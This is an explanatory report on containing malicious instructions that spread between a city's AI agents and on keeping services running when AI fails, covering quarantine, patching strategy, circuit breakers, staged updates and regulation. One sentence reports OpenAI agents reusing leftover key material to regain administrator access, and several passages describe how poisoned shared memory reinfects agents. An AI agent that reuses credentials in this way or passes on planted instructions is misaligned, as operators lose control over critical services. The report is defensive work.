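Moore and colleagues studied how quickly defenders would have to react to a worm like Code-Red v2, which infected almost 360,000 computers in 14 hours in July 2001. They counted a defence as fully effective if it kept infections below 1 percent of vulnerable computers for 24 hours in 95 percent of simulated outbreaks.

One study compared two ways to contain a computer worm. Address blacklisting blocks traffic from each computer after someone detects that it is infected. To contain the worm, it had to take effect within 20 minutes. An infected computer took about that long to find and infect another, so faster blocking kept the average number of computers each one infected (R0) below 1. Content filtering recognises the worm's code and could take up to two hours, because a single detection was enough to block every copy. But it works this well only if all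 copies look alike, and AI agents often reword the messages they pass on.

A worm that searched for targets 100 times as fast would leave defenders about two minutes to respond, even with content filtering. Moore and colleagues concluded that defences had to be automatic. In the worked example, an infected agent causes one new case every 75 minutes on average. That would leave people time to respond, but nobody has measured the rate in a city.

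These reaction times assume that every network takes part. When customer networks in 75 percent of the internet's larger networks filtered traffic after two hours, the simulated Code-Red worm still reached over a quarter of vulnerable computers. The worm reached less than 5 percent when only the 40 best-connected internet providers filtered traffic, because most traffic between networks passes through a few providers. A city might therefore gain more from filtering at the few systems that carry most messages between agents than from protecting most of its departments.

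A fast worm can spread through even small gaps in filtering. Filtering by the 100 best-connected providers covered 99.7 percent of the paths between networks, but a worm ten times as fast as Code-Red still infected at least 18 percent of vulnerable computers within a day, no matter how quickly the providers reacted.

### Quarantine, clean-up and reinfection

Operators have to find an infected agent before they can isolate it. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) describes GUARDIAN, a system that represents agents' interactions as a changing network and flags patterns such as escalation and collusion. This could reveal an outbreak even when each message looks harmless. However, stronger monitoring and control can make agents work together less efficiently, according to the survey.

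A city can quarantine an agent without switching it off. Schneier's *Internet Quarantines* describes products that check computers before they join a private network and sometimes confine those that fail the check to a restricted part of it. A city could similarly let a suspect agent keep answering simple questions but block it from writing to other agents or shared files.

Resetting an agent does not clean shared memory, so the agent can be reinfected. Suppose it reads a malicious instruction in a shared database four times a day, with a 20 percent chance of adopting it each time. If those chances are independent, the agent has a 59 percent chance of being reinfected on the first day. Stopping agents within an hour does little good if the database keeps infecting them for months.

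Operators therefore need to clean shared memory before they restart the agents that use it, or block the agents' access to it until it is clean. They also need to cancel any passwords and access keys the agents could have copied. In July, one group of OpenAI's agents used key material left by an earlier group to regain administrator access.

*Agents of Chaos* (2026), a review of attacks on agents, still lists cleaning poisoned memory, replacing credentials and notifying affected systems as future work.

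An agent's protection can also wear off. In the model by Niu and colleagues, an agent that knows a claim is false cannot catch it, but becomes susceptible again once it loses the correction. In the worked example, R0 would fall below 1 only if more than 37.5 percent of agents held the correction at any time. If agents keep it for ten days on average, those without it would have to receive it within about 17 days on average.

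### Which agents to patch first

A patch or filter that gives lasting immunity helps most if it reaches the hubs first. *Efficient Immunization Strategies for Computer Networks and Populations* (Cohen, Havlin and ben-Avraham, 2003) proposes a way to find hubs without a map of the network. The operator picks an agent at random, finds out which others it communicates with, and patches one of those at random.

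This works because well-connected agents appear on many others' lists of partners. In the earlier example, 90 percent of agents have two links and the other 10 percent, the hubs, have 22, so a randomly chosen partner is a hub about 55 percent of the time. If the malicious instruction crosses every link, the formulas from Cohen and colleagues give the following results for a large, randomly wired network.

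| Agents to patch | Share needed to prevent a large outbreak | What the operator must know |
|---|---|---|
| Random agents | About 92% | Nothing about the links |
| Random partners of random agents | About 31% | The partners of the agents chosen |
| Hubs first | About 10% | Every agent's number of links |

Cohen and colleagues found that in networks with more extreme hubs, random patching had to reach nearly every node, while their method needed only about 25 percent. Patching only nodes named at least twice lowered that share further.

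Pastor-Satorras and colleagues consider patching hubs first hardly feasible when the network is only partly known. They describe an alternative in which the operator follows random links from node to node and patches each node along the way, which is as effective as patching random partners. Patching hubs first is still better if the map is nearly complete. In a comparison reported in *Friendship paradoxes in networks* (2026), it was among the best methods when only a small fraction of nodes was missing from the data.

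### Why there may be no off switch

If all infected agents depend on one company's model or one message server, the company or the server's operator can stop them together. Agents that communicate directly have no such central point of control, so each department, company or resident would have to stop their own. *An Exploration of Attacks on AI Agent Systems* (2026) notes that A2A, a protocol for agents to communicate, does not need a central coordinator, so a single weakness can spread through the whole network.

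Stopping most infected agents may only delay the outbreak. Suppose operators clean 90 percent of infected agents at once but leave them vulnerable to reinfection, and the infection keeps spreading as in the worked example with R0 = 1.6. If most agents are still uninfected, the number of cases would return to its previous level in about four and a half hours. To end the outbreak, operators would have to bring R0 below 1 as well as remove the existing cases.

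A city could reduce contagion between agents by sending all their messages through one gateway. The city could shut off the gateway to stop the messages, and could enforce filtering and rate limits more easily there. But if the gateway failed, every service that relied on it would stop.

### Agent identities and circuit breakers

Many of these measures require operators to know which agent did what and who is responsible for it. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) proposes shared systems for this. An agent ID would identify one running copy of an agent, which matters because two copies of the same model can have different users, tools and memories. Identity binding would link that copy to a legally responsible person or organisation. Certificates, which an issuer could revoke, would record facts such as which tools the copy can use.

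Other proposals in the same paper match the three quantities in the worked example more closely. Separate channels for agents' traffic could limit contacts, revoking an agent's certificate could warn other agents not to accept its messages, and incident reports could speed up detection. Rollbacks, which undo an agent's actions, could help repair the damage, but they can't reverse an ambulance's trip to the wrong address.

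Chan and colleagues point out that agent IDs are useful only if other parties recognise them, while rollbacks and tools for human oversight help even if few organisations adopt them. A city could therefore start with rollbacks and oversight tools on its own. Common IDs may take longer, since *AI Identity* (2026) found no technical standard that covers the whole process of delegating authority between agents, from granting it to withdrawing it.

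A circuit breaker would pause agents when their activity crosses a set limit. Suppose it stopped every agent after four handoffs until a person had checked it. If the checks caught every infection, no infected agent could make more than four handoffs, and R0 in the worked example would be at most 0.8, however slow the city's other monitoring was. But at four handoffs an hour, staff would have to check every agent hourly. A higher limit would require fewer checks, but the breaker might trip too late.

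Limits on single agents could also miss a problem that appears only in a group. *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) describes distributional AGI safety, a framework based on the possibility that groups of specialised agents could show general intelligence before any single agent does. A circuit breaker for such a group would have to respond to its combined activity, such as a sudden rise in messages between departments.

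Researchers have tested warnings, false memories and sandboxes on groups of AI agents. Chan and colleagues present agent IDs, certificates and rollbacks as research directions. None of the studies covered here tested a circuit breaker on a network of agents. A city could first try one in a simulation, using both a planted instruction and the surge of legitimate messages that follows a flood or a power cut, to see whether any limit stops the instruction from spreading without blocking the legitimate messages.

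## Keeping city services running when the AI fails

Blocking messages between agents does not stop cascades or shared faults. To limit those, a city needs ways to keep many units from failing at once, and a backup that can take over their work when they do fail.

### Releasing updates in stages

In a staged release, the supplier installs an update on a small group of devices, watches them for a set time and continues only if they work normally. If too many fail, the system automatically restores the previous version.

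Suppose an update for 10,000 devices contains a fault that shows in one device in 100. If the supplier first updates 1 percent of the devices, one of those 100 will fail on average. But there is a 37 percent chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) that none will fail, in which case the supplier sends the faulty update to the other 9,900.

| Devices in the first group | Chance that the fault goes unnoticed | Average number of devices that fail in all |
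|---|---|---|
| No first group | – | 100 |
| 100 (1%) | 37% | 37 |
| 300 (3%) | 5% | 8 |
| 500 (5%) | 0.7% | 6 |
| 1,000 (10%) | Under 0.01% | 10 |

The table assumes that devices fail independently and that a single failure stops the release. But devices also fail for reasons unrelated to the update. If one in 200 would have failed during the test anyway, a group of 100 would have at least one failure 39 percent of the time, even if the update had no faults. With a group of 1,000, the supplier could wait for ten failures before restoring the old version. It would then catch the faulty update about 93 percent of the time and reject a good one about 3 percent of the time.

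The main drawback of releasing updates in stages is delay, which is why CrowdStrike sent its data files to everyone at once. If an update closes a security hole, devices that haven't received it stay exposed during testing. Hitachi (2026), which makes control systems for railways and power companies, warns that AI is shortening the time between when a weakness is disclosed and when it is first used in an attack. Shorter stages are a reasonable compromise. CrowdStrike's file crashed computers so reliably that testing it on a handful of them for a few minutes would have revealed the fault.

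Automatic rollback works only if the device can still start. Some devices keep the old version of their software in a separate part of their storage and return to it if the new one fails to start properly. Many of the computers that CrowdStrike's file crashed could not recover this way.

Testing on a small first group can also miss faults that appear only under heavy load or at large scale. Suppose an update makes each robotaxi send one extra request for remote help per hour. Forty test cars would add 40 requests an hour, which the support staff might not notice, but a fleet of 4,000 would add 4,000.

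### Limits on what a controller can command

Separate, simpler equipment can check an AI's commands before they reach a machine. Traffic-signal cabinets in North America already contain such a device, called a conflict monitor. If two crossing streets get a green light at the same time, the monitor overrides the controller and sets the signals flashing. It responds the same way whether the cause is a bug, a malicious instruction or an AI's bad plan.

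For a water plant, the limits could set a range for the chlorine dose and a maximum change per hour. *Principles for the secure integration of artificial intelligence in operational technology* recommends safe operating bounds of this kind. Operational technology means the computers that monitor and control physical equipment. The US and Australian cybersecurity agencies (CISA and ASD's ACSC) wrote the guidance with seven other agencies for operators of critical infrastructure. They advise against letting AI actively control equipment without a person involved, and add that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions".

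They also prefer designs in which the control network sends data to the AI but gives the AI no permanent connection back. The AI can then recommend a pump setting, but an engineer has to enter it. This takes longer, and an engineer who has approved a thousand good recommendations may not look closely at the next one.

Limiting each device does not cap the combined effect of many devices. If 100,000 car chargers are each allowed to draw seven kilowatts, one bad command could add 700 megawatts of demand at once without breaking any charger's limit. If each charger had to wait a random time of up to 15 minutes before starting, demand would rise by about 47 megawatts a minute instead.

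A limit can also block the right action in an emergency. During a flood, for example, pumps may have to run outside their normal range. Operators therefore need a way to raise the limit, and the AI must not be able to use it.

### Local control when the cloud is lost

A traffic signal or pumping station can keep working without the cloud if it has a local controller with a simple plan, such as fixed green times for each hour of the day. The cloud sends the controller a regular signal, and the controller switches to its own plan if that signal stops for, say, 30 seconds. This fallback avoids the one case in which Korkali and colleagues found close coupling harmful.

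The controller should wait until the connection has been steady for ten minutes before switching back. If the connection came and went, as Cloudflare's service did in November 2025, a signal that switched every time could do more harm than one that stayed on its fixed plan.

Local control costs money because every site needs its own equipment and someone has to maintain a second set of instructions. The service will usually be worse, since a fixed plan does not respond to traffic. A site may also still depend on the cloud in ways that nobody has noticed. For example, a pump might run without the cloud while staff cannot change its settings because their login system is down. CISA and ASD's ACSC advise operators to ask suppliers whether a product can run without continuous access to the supplier's cloud, but disconnecting the product for an hour would be a better test.

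### Dividing the power grid into islands

Power grids can be segmented to limit contagion, as data networks can. If a failure is spreading, automatic switches can divide the grid into islands that each run on their own generators. The grids of Spain and Portugal separated from the rest of Europe's in a similar way in April 2025.

An electrical island stays powered only if its supply matches its demand within seconds. Suppose a district's generators can supply 80 megawatts but its customers are using 100. The system has to disconnect 20 megawatts of demand immediately, or the frequency will fall until the generators shut down as well. Italy could not restore this balance in 2003.

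Islands are also more fragile than the full grid. If a 30-megawatt generator fails, the district loses more than a third of its supply, while a 10,000-megawatt grid would lose 0.3 percent. Engineers therefore normally keep the grid connected and plan where to divide it, preferably across lines that carry little power. Reconnecting an island takes care because the voltage and the timing of the alternating current have to match on both sides.

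### Spare capacity in remote-support centres

The number of remote staff a robotaxi company needs depends on how often its cars ask for help and how long each request takes to handle. If 1,000 cars each ask once every two hours, and each request takes a minute, about eight people are busy on average. If a power cut makes each car ask every ten minutes, 100 people are busy.

Paying 100 people to wait for a rare power cut would be expensive. A company with 20 people on duty could instead take cars off the road, but it would have to do so before requests for help started to queue, and leave at most 200 cars running in these conditions. It could also let the cars handle dark intersections by themselves, or prioritize requests from cars blocking an intersection.

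Some Chinese cities set minimum staffing levels. According to *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026), Shanghai's rules for test and demonstration vehicles, in force since 30 October, require one remote safety officer per car, or one for every three cars with special approval. Jiangmen, in southern China, requires at least one for every three. The guide was compiled with the help of language models and is not authoritative by its own account. At one officer for every three cars, Apollo Go's 400 or so cars in Wuhan would have needed about 133 officers. Waymo has 70 operators for about 3,000 cars, or one for every 43, but their job is to answer questions rather than supervise each car.

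Shanghai also requires a company to get staff to an immobilised driverless car within 15 minutes. That is practical for one car, but if 100 stopped at once, the company would need close to 100 crews unless many of the cars were near one another. Passengers also need help while they wait. One man stranded in Wuhan said the system cut off his emergency calls several times and he had to ring customer service more than 20 times before anyone answered, 凤凰网科技 reported.

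### Manual operation and drills

People can run many services without working computers, at least for a time. In Minot, North Dakota, a ransomware attack disabled the control system of a water treatment plant that serves about 80,000 people. Operators read the gauges by hand for 16 hours, according to OKDiario's *Anthropic kept Mythos away from the public because it was too dangerous* (2026).

A larger city may struggle to provide enough staff. Suppose it has 120 pumping stations that each need a visit every four hours, and each visit takes 30 minutes including travel. The city then needs 15 people on duty at all times. If automation has reduced the team to five per shift, they can cover only 40 stations, and the city has to choose which ones in its emergency plan.

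Staff also lose skills they do not use. CISA and ASD's ACSC warn of this and suggest training people to check an AI's output against other evidence, such as a separate voltage reading or the sound and vibration of a machine. In a more demanding drill, each shift would run the service for an hour with the AI switched off. This might slow the service, so a quiet day would be a good choice, but it could reveal problems such as a manual stored on the same server as the AI.

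### Restarting from nothing

Most large power stations need electricity to start. After a total blackout, operators begin with a few plants that can start by themselves, often hydroelectric ones, and use their power to start the others. They reconnect customers in small blocks, because refrigerators and air conditioners that have been off for hours all start at once and draw more power than usual.

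City software can have circular dependencies of the same sort. If the login system needs the network, and technicians must log in to repair the network, they can't restore either one unless they have an account that works without the network. A city should therefore write down the order in which to restart services, usually with power and communications first and the AI late.

Backup batteries have to last until power returns, not just until the restart begins. Spain took more than 15 hours to restore its transmission grid in 2025. A phone mast with four hours of battery, which Townsend described as typical in 2012, would have been out of service for most of that time.

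AI agents could cause new problems when they restart after a failure. Thousands of them might query the same server in the same second and overload it, so operators should restart them in batches. An agent may also act on old messages, for example by closing a road for a flood that ended hours earlier. Giving messages an expiry time would prevent this.

### When stopping is dangerous

Many of these measures assume that a unit can safely stop when it is unsure what to do. An opinion piece in 环球网, a Chinese news site, defended the Wuhan cars by arguing that driverless cars are built to stop rather than force their way through, and that a halt in which nobody was hurt is normal for an early technology. This is reasonable for one car, but the danger from stopped cars grows faster than their number, as the Manhattan model illustrates.

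A car that has lost its connection but still has working sensors could drive slowly to the hard shoulder, a side street or the next exit, which is better than stopping in its lane. If its cameras have failed, moving may be more dangerous than standing still. The car has to choose by itself, because the company can't coordinate the fleet without a connection. When the connection works, the company can call the cars back district by district instead of halting them all at once.

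Switching off an AI that runs an essential service also disrupts that service. Suppose a faulty dispatch AI sends one ambulance in 50 to the wrong address, delaying it by 20 minutes, while working without the AI adds two minutes to every call. Over 50 calls, the faulty AI causes 20 minutes of delay and switching it off causes 100. Switching it off reduces the total delay only if more than one address in ten is wrong. But total delay is a poor guide to whether to switch the AI off, because a 20-minute delay is far more likely to kill someone than a two-minute delay.

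Dispatchers could do better than either option by keeping the AI and reading each address back to the caller. If each check takes 20 seconds and catches the errors, the total delay is about 17 minutes and no ambulance goes to the wrong place. The best response therefore depends on what the fault is and on what can replace the AI.

| Situation | Response | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The AI could do serious harm, and a tested substitute is ready | Stop it | A water plant returns to its older control program |
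| The AI makes mistakes that people can catch in time | Degrade it to giving advice | Dispatchers confirm every address |
| The AI works but has lost its connection | Degrade it to a local service | A robotaxi finds a safe place to let its passengers out |
| The AI is unsafe, and people can do the work but need time to take over | Hand over in steps, under tight limits | Operators take control of traffic signals one district at a time |

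A handover can fail if it comes too late. A dispatcher who inherits 30 open emergencies and needs a minute to understand each one will take half an hour to catch up. If an infected AI is still sending malicious instructions to others, operators may have to cut its outgoing messages before they decide what to do about the service it runs.

Someone also needs the authority to make these decisions and the technical means to carry them out. CISA and ASD's ACSC recommend contracts that let the operator, not the supplier, switch off AI features. They also recommend emergency plans that explain how to bypass or replace the AI.

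### China's rules for driverless cars

China has gone furthest in making local fallback compulsory. In February 2026, its industry ministry published draft rules for Level 3 cars, which drive themselves but need a person ready to take over. If the person does not respond, the car would have to be able to move out of the way of traffic before it stops, according to Caixin's *China Raises Safety Bar for Level 3 Autonomous Cars* (2026).

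A June version, which followed the Wuhan outage, dealt with lost connections. According to a July article by 凤凰网科技, the driving system must respond reasonably by itself when communications are unstable or remote assistance fails, rather than leave the problem to remote staff.

China issued the final standard, GB 44721-2026, on 30 July, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027. It covers Level 3 cars and Level 4 cars, which need no driver within a set area. The final text includes requirements for remote assistance, according to TechNode. According to the ministry's summary, published in IT之家's *我国首部 L3/L4 智能网联汽车自动驾驶系统安全要求强制性国标正式发布*, the standard specifies when and how a car must carry out a minimal-risk response. The summary does not mention lost communications. Baidu's Apollo unit and 18 vehicle manufacturers helped draft the standard, according to Global Times' *China releases mandatory national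 standard for autonomous driving system safety*.

The standard mainly covers individual vehicles and their manufacturers. It requires a car to drive at least as safely as a competent and attentive person, and the ministry's summary describes tests on tracks, on roads and in simulation. The summary lists no test of how a city is affected when a whole fleet responds to the same fault. If a lost connection caused the Wuhan incident, local fallback would still reduce the risk of a repeat, but it would not help if all the cars had the same flaw in their local software.

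Regulators stopped issuing new robotaxi permits in April, after the Wuhan outage, and ordered a safety review of the industry. The review ended in late June, and some cities had begun to issue permits again by late July, according to unnamed sources in The Straits Times' *China resumes issuing robotaxi licences after long freeze* (2026). One of the first went to Momenta for trials in Shenzhen. The cause of the outage was still unpublished, so outsiders could not judge whether the review had dealt with it. Regulators had treated the outage as a problem for the whole industry, but a permit covers only one company's operations, not their effect on other services.

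### Guidance and law for critical services

The guidance from CISA and its partners, which NSA (2025) announced on 3 December 2025, is voluntary. It comes closer than the Chinese standard to covering how failures spread. It lists "cascading compromise" among the possible effects of an attack on AI, and warns that AI can raise the risk of cascading failure by linking actions more closely. It also advises operators to list the components that depend on each AI. But the advice is for individual operators, so a water company could follow all of it without learning that a nearby power company relies on the same AI supplier.

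The EU's AI Act will impose binding duties on high-risk AI, which includes safety components in the operation of critical digital infrastructure or road traffic, or in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027. Article 14 requires that people be able to bring the system to a halt in a safe state. Article 15 requires resilience to errors, including those that arise from interaction with other systems, and lists backup and fail-safe plans as possible ways to achieve it.

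That wording partly addresses how failures spread, but each provider assesses only its own system, not the combination of systems a city has bought from ten suppliers. The Act may also miss some important systems. One of its recitals describes safety components as systems that protect infrastructure or people but are not necessary for the infrastructure to function. This would include an AI that warns of dangerous water pressure, but might exclude one that only schedules the pumps.

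### Programmes from AI companies

Anthropic launched its Critical Infrastructure Defense Program on 8 October 2026. According to an announcement reproduced by ETV Bharat, it offers Claude models, on-site engineers and research to companies that provide security, equipment and technology to power and water operators. Hitachi, a founding partner, says the aim is to find and fix software weaknesses faster.

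US power companies had begun similar work before the launch. Duke Energy and others gained access to Anthropic's tools in late summer and are using them to look for flaws, according to Infobae's *Eléctricas de Estados Unidos usan la IA Mythos de Anthropic* (2026). The article also cites Anthropic's figure of at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities that partners in an earlier programme, Project Glasswing, reported between April and July. The flaws must then be fixed, but Hitachi points out that operators of essential services often cannot shut a system down to install a patch.

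The programme mostly deals with individual products and operators. Repairing a widely used controller can still prevent the same fault in many cities, and fixing weaknesses leaves a worm fewer ways to spread. But if most suppliers search for flaws with the same model, they may all miss the same ones. Neither Hitachi's description nor Anthropic's announcement mentions testing how a failure would spread from one service to another.

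In September, OpenAI announced a larger $1 billion programme that includes subsidised access to its models for water systems, electricity providers and local governments, according to Axios' *OpenAI launches plan to protect critical infrastructure from AI cyberattacks* (2026). Anthropic has a separate programme of up to $15 million for state, local, tribal and territorial governments. Smaller governments can apply for up to $100,000 each, according to StateScoop's *Anthropic launches $15M cyber defense program*. Anthropic provides the money as credits for using Claude, so a city would still have to pay for batteries, spare operators and drills.
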